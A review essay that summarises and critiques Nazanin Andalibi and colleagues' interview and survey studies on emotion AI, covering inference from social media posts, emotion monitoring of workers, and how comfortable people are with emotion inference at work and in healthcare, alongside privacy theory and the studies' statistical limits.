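# Emotional privacy in the work of Nazanin Andalibi and her coauthors

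## Inferring emotions on social media, and why users saw a privacy problem

Emotion AI, or emotion recognition, is software that claims to infer a person's emotions or moods from data such as a video of their face, their voice, their heart rate, or text such as a year of their social media posts. The software labels the person, for example as "frustrated", and this label is called an emotion inference. The person labeled is the data subject, who may never have used or heard of the software. Hindi (2025), in *Andalibi: Emotion recognition can pose harms to users, workers*, lists some places where emotion AI is already used: video-call platforms that analyze moods, school software that looks for distracted students, and cars that monitor the driver for anger or impairment.

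Nazanin Andalibi, a researcher at the University of Michigan School of Information, studies the people whose emotions platforms try to infer. Hindi quotes her on what a platform might do once it knows, "or thinks it knows", that a user is depressed or anxious. It might, for example, advertise products that do the user no good. In 2023 she and two coauthors named the interest at stake emotional privacy, meaning privacy over one's emotions and freedom from emotional manipulation. The idea goes back to interviews with social media users in the summer of 2019.

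Scientists disagree about whether the software can do what its makers claim. Much of it builds on the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six basic, universal emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Barrett and four coauthors (2019), in the review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, challenged the practice of inferring emotions from facial movements. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, recount fieldwork in indigenous communities that also casts doubt on it. When people label faces in their own words, they agree across cultures only on how pleasant and how aroused the face looks. Simhon and colleagues' own experiment, however, found that faces carry more information than that. They filmed 110 Israeli students, chins on a rest, with an ordinary, a near-infrared and a thermal camera while the students watched short videos. A classifier picked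 the right one of five emotional categories 43.65% of the time, against 20% by chance, and pleasantness and arousal could not account for the result. The classifier was still wrong more than half the time, in a laboratory setup that no social media company has. For written text, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared authors' own emotion labels with those given by outside readers. Neither human readers nor large language models matched the authors' labels well, though the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison, and newer models may come closer. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) still described the classification of emotions as an unsettled question in machine learning.

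### Contextual integrity and the inferred emotion

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a user who has told three hundred friends about a breakup can still lose privacy on the subject. The theory holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from. It does not equate privacy with secrecy or simply with control. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects a specialist to hear of it, but if the patient's employer hears of it too, those norms have been broken, even though the patient disclosed the illness willingly.

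Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes it on and the recipient gets it. The information type is the kind of fact involved, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent, payment or legal compulsion. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

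Suppose a woman tells her Facebook friends that she has barely slept since her relationship ended, and the company's software infers distress from the post. *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (Roemmich and Andalibi, 2021) describes a similar real case, a Facebook program that scans posts for signs of imminent suicide risk. When the program flags a user, it suggests a crisis line and offers a chat with a crisis worker. The case also goes to a human reviewer, who decides whether the company will involve the police.

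| Parameter | Her post to friends | The inference of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The company's software, which derives the label from her post |
| Recipient | The friends she chose | The company, then perhaps a reviewer or the police |
| Information type | What she wrote about sleep and a breakup | A judgment about her mental state |
| Transmission principle | She tells friends, as friends | The terms of service, with no separate request and no way to opt out |

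Only the subject is the same in both columns, and she has typed nothing new in between. The company and its users disagree most about the last row. A Facebook representative told a journalist that people opt in to the scanning by using Facebook. Roemmich and Andalibi reply that this consent offers a false choice, since many people, especially marginalized people, depend on the site for support they may not find elsewhere.

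Nissenbaum treats a changed parameter that departs from established norms as a reason for suspicion, which a defender can answer by showing that the new flow of information serves the values of the setting better than the old one did. Defenders of a suicide-prevention program could argue that it saves lives. Roemmich and Andalibi nonetheless hold that such a program violates contextual integrity, because the software has to scan most or all posts to be effective and so cannot respect each user's wishes about who learns what. This is a good argument that users' wishes conflict with the program's reach, but a weaker argument that those wishes should take priority. The company could scan only the posts of people who agreed, but it would then miss some people in danger, and choosing between the two approaches requires a judgment about how much that matters.

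The example also doesn't quite fit the theory. Nissenbaum's vocabulary suits information that one party passes to another, but here the software produced the fact "this woman is in distress," which nobody had held in that form before. And the table has no row for purpose, meaning whether the company intends to help her or sell her something. Andalibi's group later proposed purpose as a sixth parameter.

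### Thirteen users and their objections

In *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss (2020) studied what people in the woman's position think. They shared a screening survey through their own social media accounts and on the Detroit and Houston pages of Craigslist. They got 100 responses, contacted 20 people and interviewed 13. All were Americans aged 20 to 58 who had had both good and bad emotional experiences in the past year (a new job, the end of a relationship, an illness) and had posted about them. Nine were women, one was a man, five were people of color, and most had been to college. The interviews lasted 77 to 120 minutes.

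The interviewer asked each participant to recall such an experience and then to imagine that the platform had used computational methods to detect what they felt. The three scenarios differed in how much the user had disclosed. In the first, the user had stated the feeling outright. In the second, the user had only hinted at it. In the third, the user had posted nothing about it, and the platform could use only other traces, such as shopping and reading. Grill and Andalibi (2022) print the scenarios in full in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*.

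All three of the group's social media papers from 2020 to 2022 are based on these 13 interviews. The 2020 and 2022 papers have identical participant tables, and the 2021 paper gives the same recruitment figures and interview lengths. Because the papers share the same data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers say they did not aim to generalize from their small American sample, which was chosen for variety. It can show what people think and why, but measuring how many people think it requires a survey. Andalibi and Buss cite one by Andrew McStay in the United Kingdom, in which 50.6% of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, 30.6% would accept it if the data were anonymous, and 8.2% would accept it even with their identity attached.

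Most of the 13 participants disliked the idea, several strongly. Andalibi and Buss sorted the answers by theme rather than by Nissenbaum's parameters, but many of the objections fit the parameters well. The only man in the sample, aged 22, objected to the terms, because nobody had given permission. A 58-year-old woman was not much troubled that predictions happen, but she was troubled a lot by the recipient if they reached someone with direct power over her. A 23-year-old woman could accept a platform detecting what she felt now, but not predicting what she would feel later, which is a different type of information.

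Other answers fit less well. A 20-year-old called detection an invasion of privacy whether its purpose was good or bad, which left no terms on which it would be acceptable. A 27-year-old worried that a machine's guess at a feeling the user never expressed would become an "emotion of record", the only evidence anyone would have in the year 2200. The 58-year-old woman with depression feared a loop in which the platform would notice her low mood, show her articles that matched it, and deepen it. She also feared that companies able to read and steer feelings could serve totalitarian politics. In these last cases, the harm comes more from what someone does to the user with the information than from where the information goes.

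Four participants were not entirely uncomfortable. One, aged 24, said people make assumptions about each other all the time, though she still wanted to know how the software arrived at its assumptions. Another, aged 52, said it did not bother her because she posted nothing radical, but she also compared secret emotion detection to cameras inside the house. The 2022 paper helps explain this. In it, she says she would be fine with emotion detection if the company told her beforehand and asked permission, but she minded finding out later.

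Andalibi and Buss's main proposal, drawn from these answers, is to treat "emotional data" as sensitive. They define it as data from which emotional states can be inferred, either directly, as when someone writes that they are sad, or indirectly, as from a black-and-white photograph taken in a sad mood. Earlier privacy research had listed health, location, web browsing, age, finances and private communication as highly sensitive, and the participants gave reasons for adding emotions to the list. They considered feelings as intimate as a therapist's notes, and thought that anyone who knows a person's feelings can influence that person's behavior. An earlier Pew survey had found that users' comfort with data collection depends on its purpose, but some of the 13 participants said that purpose made no difference for emotions.

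The authors proposed this definition, not the participants, and it has a weakness. What can be inferred from a photograph depends on the software, so as inference improves, more ordinary data becomes emotional data, until the category covers nearly everything a person does online. That may describe the problem fairly, but it makes an awkward rule, because a legal category of sensitive data is useful only if some data falls outside it. The definition also applies to the input, the post or picture, while much of what frightened the participants was the software's output.

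### Help that some users wanted for others

The 2021 paper examines the most favorable case for the technology, in which the platform infers users' feelings in order to help them. The interviewer asked participants how they would feel if the platform stepped in to support their wellbeing, and let them imagine what that might involve. Most still did not want it. They thought the software fell short of a friend or therapist in care, training, moral motive and shared humanity. A 24-year-old who had been suicidal recalled that Google's automatic offer of a hotline number had not seemed very effective. Several participants assumed that the real aim would be to make money.

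A minority of participants also saw possible benefits, which they raised without being asked directly. Some would welcome emotion inference in mental health research if the people concerned knew about it. Some thought it could bring support to those who have none; a woman of 43 mentioned people without family who turn to social media to cry for help. The most commonly mentioned benefit was preventing grave harm, such as suicide or a school shooting. This minority was thinking of benefits to other people rather than themselves, and still had reservations. Most participants were negative about the effects on others too, and expected them to suffer from renewed trauma, inaccurate health information, misplaced surveillance, and interventions triggered by wrong predictions. Some said they would be more comfortable if the inference were accurate and the help suited the situation and left the person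 better off. The woman of 58 thought an intervention would be good as long as nobody forced it on the user.

Roemmich and Andalibi speculate that company publicity about AI and safety has shaped these friendlier views. That may be true, but the interviews don't test it. A simpler reading is that people will give up some privacy when they think a life is at stake, and more readily when the privacy is someone else's. Roemmich and Andalibi's concern about mistaken inferences is better supported. Police sometimes hurt people in crisis when they come to check on them, and a false alarm exposes someone who was never in crisis to the same danger. In the United States, police violence falls disproportionately on Black, Brown and Indigenous people.

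Roemmich and Andalibi write that they aim to bring forward the views of the people affected, not to say whether such interventions should exist. They then conclude that the interventions, as participants imagined them, are incompatible with responsible AI under current American practice and regulation. The distrust and the conditions came from the participants, but the conclusion about American practice is Roemmich and Andalibi's own, and it rests as much on their reading of the law and of policing as on the 13 interviews.

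### Accuracy as part of the trouble

Grill and Andalibi returned to the interviews to ask whether more accurate software would ease some of these concerns, and found that for several participants accuracy made things worse. A 28-year-old woman said she would be "probably more okay" with emotion recognition that misread her, and that an accurate reading would feel bizarre. The 27-year-old who had worried about the emotion of record feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which young people who are still learning what they feel accept the software's reading of their emotions.

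Others wanted accuracy, at least sometimes. A 36-year-old mother did not want a snarky post about her child mistaken for her real feelings. The same 28-year-old woman would rather see an advertisement for a yoga class after a breakup than one for engagement photographers. People seem to want the inference to be right when it will affect what happens to them, and would rather the platform not know when nothing needs to happen. Grill and Andalibi take participants' discomfort as a reason to make ambiguity and inaccuracy design principles for platforms. As a general rule, this goes further than the interviews do, since participants who could imagine accepting crisis interventions wanted high accuracy there.

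Participants also offered folk theories, the informal explanations laypeople use to understand systems they cannot inspect. Some reasoned that the software must work because there is so much data, or because AI is smart. Others doubted that it could, because people perform online, posts show only a small part of a life, real feelings stay inside, and the engineers do not understand emotions either. These doubts overlap a good deal with the scientific ones. The privacy objection applies whether or not the software works, because a wrong inference creates a false record of the user and a correct one gives the company information the user chose not to share.

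Openness from platforms eased participants' concerns only somewhat. Participants wanted to know which data a platform used, what it inferred about them and why. The 27-year-old would let companies keep the algorithm secret if they published its purpose and output. The 20-year-old would still be uncomfortable, but less so. A 25-year-old woman pointed out that what a company told her might not be true. Most participants hoped to use the information to post more carefully or to leave the platform, and Grill and Andalibi note with some concern that nobody mentioned acting together with other users. Leaving is easy for some people, but those who rely on the platform for support would lose a lot.

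By 2022, the group had documented well why people might object to emotion inference even when it is accurate and kindly meant. It had a name for the data, "sensitive data", but not yet for what the data subject stands to lose. The term describes a kind of information and suggests rules for handling it, so it fits the complaint about being known better than the complaint about being steered. Participants made both complaints, often together. The interviews also dealt with imagined systems on platforms that users can leave, though they lose something by doing so. Several participants said they would delete their accounts, but it is much harder to leave when an employer is inferring the emotions.

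## Workers under emotion monitoring, and the definition of emotional privacy

For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers between June and October 2021. Six believed their employers already used emotion AI on them: three customer service representatives, a schoolteacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine, including a custodian, a social worker and an immigration officer, knew of no such software at work. The interviewer asked these nine what monitoring they did know of, then had them imagine that it could also detect emotions. A worker who mentioned security cameras, for example, pictured cameras that could detect moods.

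The team recruited workers through Facebook advertisements, occupational forums on Reddit, and Prolific, a service that connects researchers with participants. To avoid attracting only people already upset about emotion AI, it looked for workers aware of employer monitoring in general. The interviewer did not use the words "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant used them first, and left privacy questions to the end.

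One of the six worked in a call center that analyzed webcam recordings for emotions. His employer required staff to sign a consent form for "camera tracking" to keep their jobs, and a coworker who did not sign willingly had to leave. None of the other five mentioned being asked for consent. The healthcare aide described a colleague who had not yet announced her pregnancy. Their employer ran emotion analytics on video and audio of staff with patients, and questioned the colleague about her negative emotions and lack of warmth. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

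These are the study's two most serious cases, and in both the worst harm happened to a coworker of the person interviewed. The researchers also had to take the workers' word that the software existed and that it inferred emotions. A supervisor could have put the pregnant woman in the same position without any software, by noticing a cold manner. Only four of the six monitored workers appear in the paper's examples. The screening is also a little unclear. According to the appendix, the team invited only people who reported automatic collection of information such as their mood, stress or fatigue, which is hard to reconcile with the nine interviewees who knew of no emotion AI.

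Roemmich and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that people may misjudge how they would react to an imagined system. They answer that they sought depth rather than generality, that they stopped recruiting when new interviews yielded no new themes, and that the two groups raised much the same themes. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the nine had to imagine software that works. Their answers therefore cannot show what real software does to people, though they are better evidence of what workers value.

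### Employers' earlier attempts to look inside workers

Roemmich and colleagues trace employers' efforts to learn what workers feel back to the 1920s, when companies started using surveys and interviews to draw out sentiments that workers had not voiced. By the 1960s psychological and personality tests were common, and by the late 1970s many employers used polygraphs and voice stress analyzers to catch lies. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Employers otherwise kept expanding their monitoring with little restraint, adding keystroke logs, screen captures and video.

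The polygraph is the closest ancestor of emotion AI, since both infer a state of mind from bodily signals. But a polygraph test lasts a limited time and the person tested knows about it, whereas emotion AI can run all day, and some products draw on email, wearable sensors and location data without the employee's knowledge. The 1988 polygraph law is still a useful precedent, because it barred most private employers from using the method instead of regulating what they did with the results. No US federal law does the same for emotion AI. Tech Brew contrasts this with the European Union, which bans the technology at work except for medical or safety reasons.

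### What emotional labor protects

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term emotional labor for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it, as when a call-center worker stays cheerful with an abusive customer. Later research mostly studied how this harms workers. Roemmich and colleagues point out that it also helps workers by hiding their actual feelings. Hochschild wrote of an "inner jewel" that even a powerful employer does not get to see.

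Two theories of privacy help explain why this matters. The psychologist Irwin Altman described privacy as a continual adjustment, in which people open up or close off until others have as much access to them as they want to give. Sandra Petronio, a communication scholar, built on Altman's work by proposing that people regard private information as their own. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner and takes on rules about passing it along, and breaking those rules violates privacy. The social worker in the study accepted employee surveys about feelings because she could choose whether to answer, but she objected to software that would infer her feelings from her writing or her body. In Altman's terms, the software would take away the control over the boundary that she had with the survey. Petronio's theory fits the case less well, because the employer would be acting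 as co-owner of something she never confided.

The participants thought the emotions they showed were their employer's business, but the emotions they felt were not. One teacher, whose school did not use emotion AI, said, "you don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling." She did not want software to report even that she was happy. Emotional labor lets workers show the expression the job requires while keeping their feelings private, but emotion AI is supposed to detect the feelings themselves. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that emotion AI forces workers to perform more emotional labor and takes away the privacy that this labor gave them.

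The evidence that emotion monitoring forces more emotional labor is fairly direct. One customer service representative said that when the software rated her as not perky enough during a call, she got a whispered prompt to smile more. The best evidence for the loss of privacy comes from the monitored teacher, whose employer analyzed her face and voice during remote lessons. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and feared that her expression would reveal this, so she learned to control her face and lower her voice. The immigration officer, imagining such a system, feared it would identify officers who disliked changes they could not safely criticize aloud.

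The two halves of the conclusion are in tension. The software can prompt a smile by reading only the emotion a worker displays, but to take away her privacy it has to read the feeling behind the display, and the interviews do not show that it could. The teacher's solution makes sense only if a controlled face could fool the system. Her case suggests that emotional labor still protected her but took more effort. Roemmich and colleagues reply that workers experience the software as reading their inner thoughts and emotions, and that this belief has real consequences whatever the software's limits. That is right, but it supports a more modest claim, that emotion AI makes workers put more effort into hiding their feelings.

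Roemmich's *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (2025) analyzes promotional materials from companies that sell emotion AI for hiring and finds authenticity among their themes, alongside accuracy and fit. An employer who tests whether an applicant is authentic is trying to see past the emotions she displays. Ingber and Andalibi (2025) examined emotion AI in job interviews, where applicants are under pressure to look calm and eager whatever they feel and have even less power than employees to object.

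### The definition and Westin's four states

Roemmich and colleagues define emotional privacy only as "privacy over one's emotions", and argue separately that people should have a right to this privacy and to freedom from emotional manipulation. Their paper quotes a 2019 research note from the consultancy Gartner that had already told companies to respect people's right to be free from emotional manipulation. *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a later paper by Roemmich and Andalibi, includes both ideas in the definition itself.

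Being known and being manipulated often go together, but either can happen without the other. The monitored teacher said her employer used emotion metrics to "coach" teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned that those who did not comply might not be rehired. The metrics helped the employer apply this pressure, but a principal could apply it without them. An employer could also collect emotion inferences and never act on them. The definition leaves unclear whether manipulation that uses no emotional information violates emotional privacy. If so, the term covers a good deal of ordinary bad management. Otherwise, freedom from manipulation is mainly a reason to protect emotional privacy and need not be part of the definition.

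The privacy half is clearer in the later paper, which borrows four states of privacy from the legal scholar Alan Westin:

- **Solitude:** a person can have feelings that nobody else observes.
- **Intimacy:** she can share feelings within close relationships, which the sharing strengthens.
- **Anonymity:** she can have or express feelings without others identifying or tracking her.
- **Reserve:** she can limit what others know about her feelings, and they respect the limit.

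Several participants in the 2023 study described losing or protecting one of these states, though the study did not use Westin's work. A school employee expected that under emotion AI she could relax only outside work, so she would have no solitude during the day. The call-center workers complained about the software only face to face to avoid being recorded, which preserved a little of what Westin calls intimacy. The teacher who controlled her facial expressions was protecting her reserve.

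Reserve matters most at work, where people are seldom alone or anonymous and often not among friends. It also depends on other people's tact, as when a colleague notices red eyes and chooses not to mention them. Roemmich calls it a privacy act to feel one thing and express another, as a frightened parent does when reassuring a child. But people constantly read each other's faces, usually without doing anything wrong, so an account of emotional privacy has to explain why the employer's software is different. The interviews suggest some answers: the software watches continuously, it can leave a record, and the people who see the record can fire the worker. In *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) asks whether emotional privacy is a moral right.

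### The harms workers described

Roemmich and colleagues classified the harms using a typology by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who had not designed it for AI. The interviews included examples of seven of its categories. The last column sorts the same examples by cause, which makes it easier to judge how much improving the software would help.

| Harm | Example from the interviews | Main cause |
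|---|---|---|
| Psychological | The call-center worker felt a constant worry | Being watched |
| Autonomy | His coworkers had to consent or lose their jobs | Being watched |
| Physical | A customer service representative said the monitoring drained her | Being watched |
| Relationship | The healthcare aide and her colleagues asked why their employer did not trust them | Being watched |
| Economic | Managers doubted a call-center employee whose review suggested low job satisfaction | What the employer did with the inference |
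| Discrimination | The pregnant woman had to explain her mood and later left | What the employer did with the inference |
| Reputational | A manufacturing team lead with a stern face expected the software to misread her | Error |

All but the last of these examples come from workers who said they had experienced emotion AI. The team lead was imagining it.

Roemmich and colleagues describe three more harms that they think the typology does not quite capture. First, monitoring worsens the damage emotional labor already does, until workers feel estranged from themselves. Second, this burden falls unevenly. Two Black women, the customer service representative who got the whispered prompts and the healthcare aide, had to stay warm toward racist customers and patients while software checked their emotions. Both had found a way to see this as a challenge to prejudice. Third, monitoring has a chilling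 effect on feelings themselves. The monitored teacher, whose students sometimes told her she looked fat, said she felt she was not allowed even to have negative emotions at work, because her employer might investigate.

The authors concede that the heavier emotional labor resembles psychological harm and that its unequal distribution resembles discrimination. A lawyer could probably fit both into Citron and Solove's categories. The chilling of feelings is the strongest candidate for a new kind of harm, because Citron and Solove describe autonomy harm as concerning people's freedom to make choices, and people do not ordinarily choose to be angry. But the evidence for this chilling is limited, consisting mainly of what the teacher and the healthcare aide said about themselves.

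### What better accuracy would change

Emotion AI makes mistakes at work as it does elsewhere. Roemmich and colleagues cite a workplace study in which leading emotion metrics did not match workers' own reports, and research that found racial bias in anger detection. An employer who fears liability for workplace violence might act on a false reading of anger, and the worker could end up facing the police. More accurate software would prevent some of these mistakes and help the team lead with the stern face.

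Even if software labeled a worker's emotion correctly, a manager could mistake its cause. The insurance adjuster in the study said that his feelings at work often have nothing to do with work, and gave bad news about a relative as an example. If the software correctly labeled him sad after such news, his manager could still wrongly conclude that he disliked his job.

Accurate monitoring would still harm workers who suffer from being watched. They would still have to sign the form and would still take the monitoring as a sign of distrust. In an article on the website of the University of Michigan School of Information, Andalibi quotes a survey participant with several health conditions, who said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health". In another article for the school, she reports that workers become anxious and distracted when they try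 to get favorable readings from the system, and perform worse as a result.

Believing that software monitors their emotions can harm workers even if no such software is running. If an employer announced emotion monitoring and installed dummy cameras, the adjuster who expected to become "a bit paranoid" would presumably still become so. The chilling of feelings seems to depend on belief too, since a worker has little reason to avoid feeling angry unless she thinks the anger will show. An employer could relieve some of this by telling staff that the software measures only their expressions, and does so badly. But this would do little for the customer service representative, because her readings counted toward her metrics whether or not she believed in them.

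Accurate emotion AI would make matters worse for some people. The immigration officer feared that the software would correctly identify which officers disagreed. The pregnant woman's trouble began with a reading of negative emotions that, according to her colleague, was correct. An audit manager in the study welcomed emotion AI because it could give her company "concrete data" for building a case against an employee it wanted to fire. An inference would serve that purpose whether or not it was accurate, as long as it looked official. She also thought emotion AI would be useful for detecting extreme emotions in women.

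Roemmich and colleagues are therefore right that better accuracy would not eliminate the harm, though it would spare some workers a false accusation. In a separate study, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues similarly argue that some harms would persist even if developers fixed both inaccuracy and bias.

### The case for refusal

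Roemmich and colleagues consider remedies that would let companies keep using emotion AI. Differential privacy adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can confidently trace a result to one person. Microsoft uses it in Viva, a workplace platform that shows individual wellbeing information only to the employee and gives managers group-level results. Federated learning, which trains software without gathering everyone's data in one place, could keep emotion inferences out of a central store. Companies could also add emotional harms to their existing privacy risk assessments. These measures limit who sees an inference or help a company anticipate harm, but they do not help a worker who objects to having her feelings inferred in the first place. Roemmich and colleagues therefore favor what they call critical refusal, meaning that organizations should not adopt emotion AI at all.

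Organizations must be the ones to refuse emotion monitoring, because the workers in these studies had little power to do so. At the call center, workers who declined to sign could lose their jobs. Participants in Corvite and colleagues' study expected either to conform, for example by performing more emotional labor, or to refuse, for example by quitting.

A narrower law might help by forbidding employers to use emotion inferences in reviews, promotions and firings. This would address much of the economic harm the workers described, but it would be hard to enforce, since a manager who has seen an inference can act on it and give another reason. It would also let employers continue the monitoring itself. Even on the evidence of a small study, there is a strong case for refusing software that infers individual workers' moods for managers who can fire them.

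The case against emotion AI is weaker for fatigue detection near dangerous machinery. The manufacturing team lead, who supervised such work, could see how the software might prevent accidents, though she still worried about its mistakes. Roemmich and colleagues note that detecting fatigue carries different risks from detecting anger. An employer who refused all emotion AI would give up that possible benefit and have to prevent accidents in other ways, such as shorter shifts or more breaks.

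## Judgments of emotion inference at work and in healthcare

The manufacturing team lead's openness to fatigue detection suggests that people's judgments depend partly on what an inference is for. Fifteen interviews are not enough to measure how much the purpose matters, but Roemmich and Andalibi tried to measure it with a survey, reported in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*. Between October 2021 and February 2022, they asked two groups of American adults how comfortable they would be if an employer or a healthcare provider inferred their emotions. One group of 300 matched the US population by sex, age and race. The other 385 participants came from what the authors call minoritized groups: people of color, people who have or have had a mental illness, and transgender or non-binary people.

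*ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* asked the authors to revise the manuscript. Roemmich's 2025 dissertation contains a rewritten version and lists the article as still under review. The results tables are the same in both versions, but the interpretation differs in places.

### Changing one detail at a time

The survey is a factorial vignette study, in which participants rate short scenarios that differ only in a few details. Participants imagined a computer program that detected their emotional states from records of their daily activities and device use. They rated their comfort with each scenario from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The researchers varied the setting (work or healthcare), the input (speech and text, or images and video of the face) and the purpose (14 in all). Every participant rated all 56 combinations in random order. The researchers told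 participants to assume that they had consented, that the employer or provider would keep the information as long as the law allowed, and that nobody else would see it unless sharing was part of the scenario.

Suppose a woman rates her comfort at 30 when her employer analyzes her face to assess her performance, and at 40 when the purpose is to find out whether employees might harm others. Her general distrust of employers cannot explain the ten-point difference, because the employer, the camera and the consent form are the same in both scenarios. Averaging such differences over all participants gives the effect of purpose. This method does not work for race or trust, because a participant's race and general level of trust stay the same across scenarios. The results for race and trust compare different people, who may also differ in other ways.

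Roemmich defends measuring comfort instead of acceptability by arguing that workers with few options may call a practice acceptable because they have resigned themselves to it. That is a good reason to avoid asking about acceptability, but comfort is only a proxy for a judgment about privacy. People can also be uncomfortable with something that violates no privacy norm, such as a medical examination.

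### What changed people's comfort

The setting affected comfort more than the other two details the researchers varied. Average comfort in the representative sample was 32.5 at work and 49.7 in healthcare, and the minoritized sample's averages were close to these.

The type of input had a smaller effect. At work, participants were more comfortable with speech and text than with facial images, by 2.7 points in the representative sample and 4.3 in the minoritized sample. In healthcare, the differences were 4.1 and 5.4 points. A passage in the manuscript's introduction says that people judged speech and text more negatively, but the results tables clearly show the opposite.

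The table below gives the effect of each purpose, in points, compared with a reference purpose of giving the employer or provider "data-driven insights" into people's wellbeing. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Purpose | Work, representative | Work, minoritized | Healthcare, representative | Healthcare, minoritized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect risk of harming others | +6.4* | +7.0* | −0.3 | −0.6 |
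| Share with academic researchers | +4.2* | +1.3 | −2.6* | −2.4* |
| Detect risk of self-harm | +3.2* | +2.6* | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Infer mental health of groups only | +2.6* | +2.2* | −4.3* | −4.7* |
| Identify people who need support, to plan resources | +2.2* | +3.8* | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Develop a therapy chatbot | +1.7 | +1.9* | −7.9* | −7.9* |
| Offer automatic support, such as wellbeing tips | +1.7 | +1.9* | −3.5* | −3.2* |
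| Avoid the subjectivity of surveys and observation | +0.6 | −1.4 | −3.7* | −2.4* |
| Diagnose neurological disorders earlier | +0.6 | −1.7 | +2.2* | +3.5* |
| Alert the employer or provider when someone may need support | +0.3 | −0.1 | −3.9* | −2.1* |
| Assess work performance or overall health | −0.9 | −2.6* | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Diagnose mental illness earlier | −1.3 | −2.5* | −2.0* | −0.6 |
| Infer the mental health of individuals | −3.5* | −3.7* | −5.5* | −4.7* |

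Comfort differed by 17 points between the two settings, but by only about 10 points between the best-liked and worst-liked purposes within a setting. This does not support Roemmich's conclusion in the dissertation that purpose produces the largest shifts in comfort. Trust was also strongly associated with comfort. In the representative sample, people who trusted their employer 20 points more on a 100-point scale were about 11 points more comfortable. General concern about privacy did not predict comfort.

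### Why so many healthcare purposes scored below the reference

Nearly all the healthcare differences are negative, which Roemmich and Andalibi find hard to reconcile with the theory, since healthcare exists to care for patients. But much of this pattern results from the choice of insights into wellbeing as the reference purpose. In the representative sample, it ranked second of the 14 purposes in healthcare and eleventh at work, so most purposes were bound to fall below it in healthcare and above it at work. If the therapy chatbot had been the reference, the differences for all other healthcare purposes would have been positive.

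In the representative sample, people were more comfortable, on average, with every healthcare use than with any workplace use. Adding the differences to the averages gives a score of about 44 for the chatbot, the least popular healthcare use, and about 38 for the most popular workplace use.

Roemmich and Andalibi, however, report lower predicted comfort among patients than among workers. They calculated these predictions by adding each effect to the regression's intercept, which appears to describe someone who scores zero on every scale in the model, including trust in healthcare providers. Few patients trust their providers that little, so the averages are a better guide to the two groups' comfort.

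The purposes ranked differently in the two settings. Inferring the mental health of groups ranked fourth at work and twelfth in healthcare. A group result gives a worker some protection from a manager who might use an individual result against her, but it does little for a patient who sees a doctor about her own health. The therapy chatbot ranked sixth at work and last in healthcare.

After rating each set of scenarios, participants described in their own words what benefits and harms they expected. Corvite and colleagues analyzed the answers about work in 2023, and *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (2024), by Roemmich and four coauthors, reported the answers about healthcare. Roemmich and Andalibi confirm that both sets of answers come from this survey. Because the same participants gave the ratings and the answers, the answers can help explain the ratings but are not independent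 evidence for them. Participants had also just read scenarios that suggested benefits, so some of the benefits they listed may repeat what they had read.

The answers about healthcare are consistent with the chatbot's low score. Participants worried about wrong diagnoses, less human contact, and losing their say in their treatment. Some feared that a false alarm could lead to involuntary commitment, which may be why preventing harm was no more popular in healthcare than the reference purpose.

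Corvite and colleagues analyzed answers about emotion AI at work from 395 people, 289 from the representative sample and 106 from the minoritized one. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even after reading 28 scenarios that mostly implied one. Others thought emotion AI might make the workplace safer, but only if it was accurate and the employer used it for nothing else. They feared that the employer would later use the same inferences against them. Another 15.9% thought early detection of a health condition could help them. Yet diagnosing mental illness was one of the least popular purposes at work, perhaps because workers don't want their employer to learn of an illness before they do.

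### Differences between and within the samples

According to Roemmich and Andalibi, minoritized participants were consistently more concerned than the general population, but more favorable to purposes that might improve support or access to care. The evidence for greater concern is weak. For work, average comfort was 32.5 in both samples, to within a tenth of a point, and for healthcare it was 49.7 against 50.0. Roemmich and Andalibi base their claim on the minoritized sample's lower intercepts, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

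Minoritized participants' greater interest in support is more plausible, though still unproven. They rated identifying patients who need support 1.3 points above the reference purpose, while the representative sample rated it 1.2 points below. Roemmich calls this a statistically significant reversal, but the test statistic is 1.84, short of the authors' own threshold of 1.96. Four of the 54 such comparisons between the samples met that threshold, and chance alone would produce two or three. None of the four concerned a purpose that offers people support.

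The written answers are still a reason to take the pattern seriously. Participants, most of them from minoritized groups, described healthcare providers who did not listen to their mental health concerns. Some hoped that an emotion inference would make a provider believe them, but also feared that the software would repeat the provider's prejudices. A second source of evidence can help a patient more when her doctor dismisses what she says, but it can also harm her more if it is wrong.

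The two samples are a blunt way to study such differences. The representative sample already included 103 people of color and 117 people with a current or past mental illness. The minoritized sample was also much younger: about two in five were under 28, against fewer than one in five in the representative sample, and the model leaves out age. (The manuscript's demographic table for the minoritized sample adds up to 413 people instead of 385, so the share is approximate.)

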